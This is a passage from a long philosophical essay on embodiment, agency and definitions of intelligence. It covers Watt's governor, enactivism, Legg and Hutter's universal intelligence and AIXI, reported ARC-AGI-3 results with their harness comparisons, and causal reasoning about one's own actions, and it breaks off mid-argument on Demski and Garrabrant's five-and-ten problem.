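James Watt's governor follows no instructions. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve, so the engine slows down. The angle of the arms, θ, obeys this equation:

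d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, *n* is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* represents friction. The rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction slows their swing. A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ.

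Van Gelder argued that the governor regulates the engine without computation or representations. He thought "representation" too crude a word for the relationship between the angle of the arms and the speed of the spindle, because the two match only when nothing is changing, and each continuously influences the other. For example, arms half a metre long settle at about 38 degrees if the spindle turns steadily at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees if it turns at 6. If the load drops and the spindle quickly speeds up from 5 to 6, the arms need time to rise. As they pass 45 degrees, they are at the angle for a steady speed of about 5.3, but the spindle is already turning faster than that. Van Gelder suggested that cognition may work more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

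The delay is not a good reason to deny that the arms represent speed. A thermometer just placed in hot water also reads too low for a while, and we say its reading is wrong. William Bechtel, another philosopher, argued that the arms do represent the speed, because the valve uses their angle to adjust the steam. Shea's theory seems to support him. The designers built the governor to keep the speed steady, and it succeeds because the angle of its arms varies with the speed.

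Even if van Gelder is right about the governor, the speed it controls is always present and acting on the arms. In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already warned against generalising from such cases. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves abstract properties or things that are absent, don't exist or are merely possible. Someone searching for matches in a house that has none is looking for something absent. Someone rescuing valuables from a burning house has to recognise an abstract property, because a ring, a painting and an unsigned contract share no shape or colour that a simple sensor could detect.

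Clark and Toribio's argument shows that the system needs some inner state to stand in for whatever its senses can't detect. It doesn't show that such states must be sentences or symbols, since a network with suitable dynamics might also represent what is absent. Advocates of the dynamical approach could reply that human skills for dealing with absent things grew out of skills for dealing with present ones, which may be true, but the example of the governor doesn't explain how that happened.

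### Organisms that keep themselves going

In their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed the enactive view, which holds that an organism and the world it perceives take shape together through a history of action. They rejected the idea that a mind represents a world whose features are already fixed. Colour was one of their examples. Pigeons have more types of colour receptor than people do, so the same surfaces probably have different colours for them, and no instrument could determine which animal sees the right ones.

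The enactive view also builds on Varela's earlier work with Humberto Maturana on living cells. A cell continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It would fall apart if it stopped, so some things are good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium lives, not because of the sugar's chemistry alone. Enactivists treat this activity of staying alive as the source of meaning, and they define cognition in terms of it.

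In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used these ideas to define agency. Their definition has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its environment through its own activity, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends.
- Asymmetry of interaction: the system is at least sometimes the source of its interaction with the environment. A leaf that the wind carries off doesn't meet this condition.
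- Norms: the system regulates the interaction according to standards of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A muscle spasm comes from the person but doesn't meet this condition.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. It produces its own membrane, changes direction with its flagella (the long filaments that propel it), and lives or dies depending on what it finds. Individuality requires the bacterium to maintain itself, which it can do without a self-model. A thermostat does not qualify because its owner chooses the temperature and its manufacturer decided where the device ends. A chess program is excluded for similar reasons, although it is an agent in the broader sense used in reinforcement learning.

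The condition about norms is the most contentious, because many human goals have little to do with staying alive. A hunger striker acts on a standard that endangers the body, and people try to solve crosswords even though their survival doesn't depend on it. Enactivists reply that habits and social practices can also sustain themselves and so create norms of their own. But if they accept norms that don't come from metabolism, they need another reason to exclude a machine that maintains patterns of behaviour.

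Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, offer a recent version of the biological view. In their account, to be an agent, a system must compress the many details of its own workings into a few overall variables, which then constrain how its parts behave. There must also be a gap between how the system organises itself and any model an observer makes of it. The system must create this gap by building its own constraints instead of receiving them from a designer.

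| System | Compresses its own details | The result constrains its parts | Generates its own gap | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Watt's governor | No | Yes, through the arms | Not applicable | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
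| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximal |

Horibe and Suzuki's main biological example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises. In nature, warmth usually means the bacterium has entered a gut, where oxygen will soon be scarce. When experimenters reversed the relationship between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the organism shapes its own constraints. They exclude language models because developers train them to meet external objectives.

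Horibe and Suzuki's third requirement depends mainly on where a system came from. They accept that the network *E. coli* uses to find food is mathematically equivalent to an observer's model of the best way to find it. But they add that even a perfect match wouldn't settle whether a system is an agent, because they care about how the match arose. Natural selection also shaped *E. coli* from outside, by killing the bacteria that responded badly. Horibe and Suzuki could answer that selection preserves whatever keeps the organism alive, while a developer can choose any objective. This difference is real, but it concerns whose purposes a system serves more than what the system can do.

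### Whether the body is a cause or a part

Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agent show that behaviour can depend on the body and the surroundings as well as the controller. Many supporters of embodied cognition go further and say that body and world are parts of the cognitive process. A 2015 article quoted on the website Meaningness suggests that cognition may depend heavily on interaction with the world and "might even be constituted by" that interaction.

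The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that people often move without an argument from the claim that a brain interacts closely with something to the claim that the thing is part of the thinking. They use the metal strip in a thermostat as an example. The strip's expansion depends closely on the air in the room and, through the heater, also affects that air, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. In the same way, a brain's close interaction with a notebook or a limb doesn't make either one part of the thinking.

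Beer's agent can illustrate the difference between a cause of cognition and a part of it. Suppose someone records the readings from the agent's seven rays during one trial, then plays them to an identical network that controls nothing. If the two networks start in the same state, the second will never move but will pass through the same states as the first. For Adams and Aizawa, this would suggest that the movement merely caused the right inputs. Beer could reply that the recording works for only one trial and exists only because an agent moved. Separating causes from parts also requires a standard for what counts as cognitive, on which the two sides disagree. Adams and Aizawa require original intentionality, which would exclude most notebooks but might not exclude every process that extends beyond the skin.

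Their objection is that we can't conclude that something is part of cognition just because cognition interacts with it. This leaves open whether cognition could exist or develop without the interaction. Cases of paralysis offer some evidence. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him with curare while keeping him breathing artificially. He couldn't move or speak, but afterwards he could report what people had said and done around him. A person can therefore continue to perceive, understand and remember for a time while unable to act.

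Smith still had a body, and he had been acting all his life. His experiment counts against the claim that thinking requires moving at the time, but not against the claim that a system can become intelligent only by acting. People whose movement has been severely limited since early childhood are better evidence on the second claim. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles but usually spares the senses. On average, the participants with the disease did as well on reasoning tests as children without it.

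These results make it unlikely that normal reasoning requires years of walking and handling things. But even a child who can't crawl may look towards a toy, cry for a parent or ask someone to turn a page, and each of these affects what the child experiences next. The children in the study were therefore still agents, although they had less physical control than others, so we can't infer from the results whether a system that had never acted could learn to reason.

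## Intelligence defined as success across environments, 2000 to 2026

If intelligence is defined as success in an environment, a system must act in one to be intelligent, whatever studies of people show. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most general definition of this kind.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, draw on earlier definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and arrive at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into a formula:

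Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, described by its policy.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out a total reward above 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
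- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A trillion random digits don't.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

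Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they regard preferring simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and predicts 58.

This example uses three of these environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the second, the agent guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads in each round, and earns a reward if it is right. The third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last few actions and what followed them. The other is a chess program that always presses the same button in the other two environments, which in the coin game means guessing "no heads". Legg and Hutter describe the first two games, but the complexities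 here are invented and unrealistically small.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two coins | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chess | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.131 | 0.020 |

Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue well below a simple learning program that can't play chess at all, because their measure is based on success across many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. They also suspect that people might not score very highly, because much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human senses.

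The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every environment that fits its history so far, gives simpler environments more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a practical test has to use an approximation for the same reason.

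The formula does not depend on what is inside the agent. Legg and Hutter say they would not care if an agent succeeded by using a gigantic table of prepared answers. They reply similarly to Searle's Chinese room argument, because they think understanding matters only if it affects performance. Their measure is therefore relevant to whether acting is part of the definition of intelligence, but not to whether an agent's inner states mean anything.

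They even allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having a goal or wanting to affect anything. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. This is a good reason to measure intelligence through action, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence consists of action.

### Prediction as a special case of acting

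In the game with two coins, the agent's guess affects its reward but not how the coins fall. The same is true of all pure prediction. In symbols, the probability of the next observation, *o*, is the same whatever the agent's earlier actions, *a*:

μ(oₖ | o₁, a₁, …, oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) = μ(oₖ | o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)

In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter describes prediction as "guessing the future, but not influencing it". *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* gives weather forecasting as an example. A program that forecasts storms fits the formula if we count the probability it prints as its action and its accuracy as its reward, although a strict reading of "achieving goals" would exclude it.

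Legg and Hutter treat the reward as part of what the agent perceives, so the forecaster's output does affect its next input. But the reward adds no new information if the forecaster remembers its forecast and learns whether a storm came, because it can then work out its own score. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) also moves from prediction to action, first treating a prediction as a choice that leads to a smaller or larger loss, and later letting choices affect the environment.

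For a single task, the loop between agent and environment is only a general notation. It can describe both chess, where the agent's moves change what it sees, and forecasting, where its predictions don't. But the full sum includes many environments like chess, in which the agent's actions change what it sees.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb up for none. Climbing and then sliding down in the next round gives about five times the reward of resting in both, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom. To do well, an agent has to choose between actions by predicting what would follow from each.

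One could instead keep only the environments that actions don't affect. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does roughly this with puzzles such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Matthew Mahoney proposed testing how compactly a program can store text, which is equivalent to testing how well it predicts the text. Legg and Hutter object that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", and that a powerful text compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. These are reasons to think prediction is only part of intelligence, but they don't show that a good predictor has no intelligence.

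Predicting and acting also differ mathematically, in a way that matters for the measure itself. A forecaster finds out whether a storm came regardless of the forecast, but an agent never finds out what would have followed from an action it didn't take, so it can hold a false belief about that action forever.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess could have a complexity of 1, the button game 6 and the coin game 7. The learner's score would then fall to 0.016 and the chess program's would rise to 0.502, although neither agent had changed.

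Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking can change in this way. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect that the choice among these would matter little for highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious the problems can be without such a restriction.

In Leike and Hutter's first construction, the reference machine scrambles the agent's controls. If the agent has two buttons, the machine may swap them or leave them alone, separately at each step, and every pattern of swaps has equal weight. The agent therefore can't use what it learns about one step to predict the next. If only a fixed number of steps count, every policy is equally good. Actions still have effects in each environment, but those effects cancel out in the average. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, because even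 its shortest program must be longer than the agent's lifetime in steps.

Their second construction makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule, such as "always press left":

1. Add an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys.
2. Give this environment ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments.
3. While the agent obeys, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio of ten to one.
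4. Disobeying earns nothing with probability 10/11, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
5. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

Any policy that a computer can follow can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it, and the original AIXI can be made to score close to the minimum in the same way. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". For pure prediction, by contrast, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. Restricting the choice to simple machines is a reasonable reply, but nobody has found a principled way to pick one.

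*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Designers of practical tests face a similar choice. Molina notes that there is no consensus on which tasks to include in a combined AI benchmark or how to weight them.

### Goals and boundaries from outside

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition gives the agent a goal, whereas they think general intelligence begins with working out which problems to solve. A child who turns a stick and a puddle into a game acts intelligently before there is any score to maximise. One could not give the agent a "universal goal" instead, because actions that serve some goals frustrate others.

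Legg and Hutter's framework allows for many goals, even though the agent always seeks reward. Similarly, a dog in training always wants more treats, but its trainer can use them to teach it almost any trick. Legg and Hutter also consider making the reward part of the agent, as pain is part of a person. But if the agent fully controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues rewards. This would allow any goal that can be expressed as a reward, but the agent still wouldn't invent the goal.

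Weinbaum and Veitas also object that the definition assumes a boundary between agent and environment and leaves out the processes that create that boundary. The enactivists' bacterium, for example, produces its own membrane. Weinbaum and Veitas add that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may develop during the interaction. The latter objection is too strong, because an environment's response can depend on the whole history of the interaction. The definition therefore allows a chess opponent that studies the agent's habits, provided that a computer could simulate it.

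### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take the boundary out of the formula. They start with the earlier measure, which puts no limit on computing time, and change it in stages:

1. They limit the agent's time and memory, and let it rewrite its own program.
2. They move its program and memory into the environment, which can now alter or erase them. A separate machine still runs the program.
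3. They let the environment run the program too.

The result is this formula:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, and the sum covers everything that part might contain. The function ρ gives the probability that the world produces this content from what came before. The utility *u* measures how good the history so far is, from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight given to time *t*. The best agent is the initial content, within a length limit, that leads to the highest expected value. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations.

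Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett used. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy it. If the first three moments have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and the heart lasts for only those three, the agent scores 0.875. A better initial pattern might detect gliders and avoid them. The agent may soon move to other cells or mix with its surroundings, and the grid has no line marking where the agent ends.

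An embedded agent can't compute anything without changing its environment. Even a weather forecaster's computer warms the air around it, though this effect is too slight to make forecasting depend on acting. Orseau and Ring's definition also doesn't specify the goal, so someone has to choose the utility and the part of the world it applies to. The definition raises a new problem too, because, as Soares describes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, the agent must infer a universe that contains and computes it.

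### Chollet's definition and the move from puzzles to games

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. A program with perfect chess built in does very well at chess by Legg and Hutter's measure, but its play shows little intelligence by Chollet's because it didn't acquire that skill. The two measures overlap, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns.

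Chollet's definition doesn't mention action, and his first test, ARC-AGI-1, required none beyond giving an answer. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The examples stay the same whatever the solver does. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept this format but required longer chains of reasoning.

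The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had two reasons for changing the format. It suspected that AI developers had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This is a reason for new puzzles, but not necessarily for games. The other reason was to test abilities that static puzzles leave out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment.

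ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. If a player suspects that touching a red square opens a gate, the only way to find out is to touch one. A game therefore also measures how well the player chooses which evidence to gather, whereas in a puzzle the designer has already chosen the evidence.

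The score for a level compares *a*, the number of actions the AI took, with *h*, roughly the median for people who completed the level:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where people take 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a game of five levels. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and an AI completes the first three in 10, 20 and 10 actions, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15, or 30 per cent. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

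Acting may not be the only way to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3. Someone watching another player, like the kitten in the gondola, would see the same screens and might work out the rules. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it measures only how well a system learns when it has to gather the evidence itself.

### Two scores for the same model

The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model when the games were released, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. People could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

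The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

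ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

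The gap also raises again the question of what counts as part of the agent. Legg and Hutter's agent chooses each action based on its complete history. Here, the harness determines how much of that history reaches the model, so ARC Prize scores the model and its harness together. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

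Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence equal to people, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The designers set those goals in advance, and Astra had to discover them.

Astra's notes recorded the rules it had worked out, the position of its piece and the moves it planned to make next. The planned moves were a limited model of its own policy, like the chess program's. Astra didn't need to represent the computer it ran on, because nothing in the games could affect that computer.

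## Why an acting system must tell its actions from its observations, 2006 to 2026

A fly's nervous system responds differently to a shift in the scene depending on whether the fly caused it. Learning machines need to make a similar distinction. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, argue that an agent should treat its observations as evidence about the world and its actions as interventions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the reason with an example involving two boxes.

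### The prize or the frog

There are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A program has learned from many such episodes how the expert's choices relate to the results, but nobody tells it where the prize is. Let Θ be the box with the prize, and A the box that someone opens.

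While the program only watches, it makes no mistakes. Before the expert moves, the program gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the program infers that the prize is there, because the expert knew where the prize was.

Now the program has to imitate the expert. It considers both choices equally likely, so it picks at random and gets box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it calculates:

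P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The program now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

To correct the error, the program has to treat its choice as an intervention. It picked without knowing where the prize was, so its probability of picking box 1, *q*, was the same in both arrangements and cancels out:

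P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

The probability of finding the prize is then 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2, which is also 1/2.

Suppose the program opens box 1 and finds the frog. It updates its beliefs by multiplying the probabilities in each row of this table and dividing each product by the total of its column.

| Prize is in | Prior probability | Expert would open box 1 | Frog would be in box 1 | Product if the choice counts as evidence | Product if it does not |
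|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The deluded program has ruled out box 2 because of its own choice and box 1 because of the frog, so it has no hypothesis left and gets 0/0 for both boxes. The program that doesn't count its choice as evidence gets 0 for box 1 and 1 for box 2, which is correct.

The 0/0 arises only because the expert never makes a mistake. If the expert opened the right box 90 per cent of the time, the deluded program would correctly infer, after finding the frog, that the prize was in box 2. But before opening its chosen box, it would still expect to find the prize there with probability 0.9, when the correct probability is 0.5.

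The error does more damage when results are also uncertain. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. If an imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing, the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.2 to about 0.08, because a loss is three times as likely if another arm is the best. But an imitator that treats its own pull as evidence of which arm is best also multiplies the odds by six, so the probability rises to 0.33. On average, pulling even a bad arm makes it look better to this imitator.

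In one run of 20 rounds, an imitator of this kind pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms and settled on the best one in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains these results.

### The Bayesian control rule

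Over many steps, the corrected imitator chooses its next action with this probability:

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁ … aₜ), o₁ … oₜ)

Here the *a*'s are its actions and the *o*'s its observations. Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. An agent can follow it without calculating the whole expression:

1. Keep a probability for each possible task, such as "the prize is in box 2".
2. Draw one task at random according to these probabilities.
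3. Do what an expert would do if that were the task.
4. Observe the result, and update the probabilities according to how likely each task made that result, given the action. Then return to step 2.

*Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) calls the behaviours the agent chooses among in step 3 "operation modes". The procedure is an older method called Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun contributed a derivation of it from probability theory and the rules for interventions. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) traces the simpler approach's inconsistencies to the fact that a system's outputs do not inform it the way real observations do.

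An agent that follows the rule will eventually behave like the expert under fairly broad conditions, but it doesn't always act optimally before then. Suppose a note beside the boxes says where the prize is, and reading it slightly reduces the agent's reward. An expert who already knows where the prize is would never read the note, so an agent imitating the expert won't either. An agent that planned for the highest expected reward would read it. Ortega and Braun stress that their problem differs from the usual one of finding an optimal plan.

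### How little self-knowledge this requires

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause. In the box problem, the prize's position causes both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. If the boxes were glass, the program could see the position, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The difference is also small if the program's observations reveal almost everything the expert knew. But recordings of driving without sound omit the sirens that sometimes make human drivers brake. If a program that learned from these recordings brakes at random and counts its braking as evidence, it will expect an ambulance.

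The program also has to know what causes what. Suppose a host waits until someone picks a box and then puts the prize in it. If the program picks box 1, the host will put the prize there, so the program is right to be certain of finding it, even when it treats its choice as an intervention.

Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error by keeping the agent outside the model. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives probabilities for the next state but not for the action, so the learner can't treat its choice of *a* as evidence about anything else. Legg and Hutter's environments work the same way. A simple thermostat doesn't face the problem, because it draws no inferences from what it did.

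So the argument applies only to a system that learns a single model of actions and observations together and then acts on it while some common cause is hidden. Such a system has to mark which entries in its record are its own actions. Ortega and colleagues compare this with the efference copy, the signal thought to explain why people can't tickle themselves. In this framework, the program doesn't have to predict its next choice or represent the computer it runs on. It contains a model of the expert's policy, which it uses as its own, but it corrects the delusion by ignoring what that model implies about its past choices.

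A neural network can learn to make this correction if an expert is available during training. At each step, the network predicts what the expert would do and picks its own action at random from that prediction. The expert then reveals the right action, and the training penalises the network if it gave that action a low probability. The game continues from the network's action. Because that action never depends on the expert's hidden knowledge, the network learns not to treat it as a clue to what the expert knows.

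Recordings of experts aren't enough in general to teach a program how to act. If a recorded driver turned left and the program turns right, the recording doesn't show what the driver would have done after a right turn. Another recorded driver may have turned right, but for different reasons. More recordings don't remove this problem, so the program needs some assumptions about what the drivers knew.

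### Learning what counts as one's own action

In Ortega and Braun's work, designers decide in advance which data are actions and which are observations. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argued in 2023 that a learner could discover this distinction for itself.

Bennett imagines a learner that has only ever seen Larry in his raincoat when it was raining, and has never seen rain without the coat. The probability of rain given the coat is therefore 1, but as with the barometer, forcing Larry to wear the coat won't make it rain. Some general theories of learning are claimed to achieve the best possible accuracy without a do-operator, which is puzzling if accurate inference requires one. Bennett answers that the learners these theories describe can build an equivalent.

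His formalism does not begin with an agent and an environment. Following the enactive view of cognition, it combines them in a single task. It has five main parts:

- A test is something that is either true or false of the present state of the world. A system's vocabulary is a finite set of tests.
- A statement is a set of tests from the vocabulary that can all be true together.
- The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including the statement itself.
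- A task consists of situations and correct decisions, which are all statements. A decision contains the situation it responds to.
- A model for a task is a statement that picks out exactly the correct decisions from all the possible ones.

Suppose a system's vocabulary has three tests: "the lamp is lit", "I press the button" and "I wait". In every situation it has met, the lamp was lit and pressing was correct. The statements {press} and {lit, press} are both models for this task, because each picks out the decision to press while the lamp is lit. The extension of {press} has two members, {press} and {lit, press}, while the extension of {lit, press} contains only {lit, press}. The model {press} is therefore weaker, meaning it rules out less.

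Bennett's learner always chooses the weakest model. Here it would press the button whether or not it knew the lamp was lit. Bennett proves that this preference gives the best chance of generalising from a small task to a larger one that includes it, if every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely. Real tasks may not be equally likely. For example, if buttons usually set off an alarm when the lamp is out, the stronger model is safer. In *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Bennett reports experiments in which weak models generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

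To apply this to Larry, compare an event with the act of forcing it. These are the tests that a robot might find true in four cases:

| What happens | Tests that are true |
|---|---|
| Larry wears his coat | {coat} |
| The robot puts the coat on Larry | {coat, arm command, cloth on fingers} |
| The robot opens an umbrella | {umbrella, arm command, click} |
| Harvey puts the coat on Larry | {coat, Harvey's hands} |

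The robot's act contains everything in the event it forces, plus something more. Removing {coat} from the second row leaves {arm command, cloth on fingers}, and removing {umbrella} from the third leaves {arm command, click}. The part common to both, {arm command}, can serve as the robot's identity, just as {Harvey's hands} can serve as Harvey's. If "coat" were the only test in the robot's vocabulary, the first two rows would be the same set, and the robot could never learn to tell them apart.

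Some larger tasks require the robot to tell its actions from its observations, such as predicting whether it will rain after the robot has dressed Larry. Any model that generalises to such a task must make this distinction, and Bennett concludes that a preference for weak models will lead the learner to a model that does. He adds that the learner will need identities for other people and even objects if they affect its tasks. His thesis builds an account of consciousness on these identities, but that account needs many further assumptions.

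### Two weak points and a repair

Bennett assumes, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a system can make accurate inferences during interaction only if it doesn't confuse seeing an event with causing it. He then reasons that an optimal learner will respect this distinction whenever its vocabulary allows. His argument explains how a system could acquire the distinction, but gives no new reason to think that a system needs it.

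His first illustration, which replaces the do-operator with a variable A, also contains a slip. Larry wears the coat with probability 1 if A is true and probability 0 if A is false, so the rain has no influence on whether he wears it. Since A doesn't depend on the rain either, seeing the coat would reveal nothing about the weather, which contradicts the observations that the example started from.

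It is easy to repair the variable by giving A three values: "idle", "force on" and "force off". When A is idle, Larry decides for himself and wears the coat exactly when it rains. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, whatever the robot does:

| Value of A | Coat on rainy days | Coat on dry days | Probability of rain, given the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | On | Off | 1 |
| Force on | On | On | 0.3 |
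| Force off | Off | Off | Larry never wears it |

Ordinary conditioning now gives the right answer in each case, without a special operator, as long as the system knows the value of A. Suppose the robot forces the coat on Larry on a random half of days but keeps no record of which days those were. Out of every 100 days, Larry wears the coat on 65, and it rains on 30 of those. When Larry is wearing the coat, the robot would estimate the probability of rain at about 0.46, which is wrong whether or not it forced the coat on him.

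The repair supports Bennett's main point, since A is an ordinary variable that a system could learn. It is also consistent with Ortega and Braun's point, because the system still has to record whether it intervened. Bennett disagrees with Ortega and Braun about whether designers have to supply the distinction between actions and observations in advance.

### Agents that reason about themselves

Marking each action is no longer enough when an agent must also reason about its own computation. Demski and Garrabrant show that self-knowledge can lead to strange mistakes in this case. In a second version of their example, an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill knows its own program and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it proves one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it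 takes the five; otherwise, it takes the ten.

The agent will take the five if it searches for long enough. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0":

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
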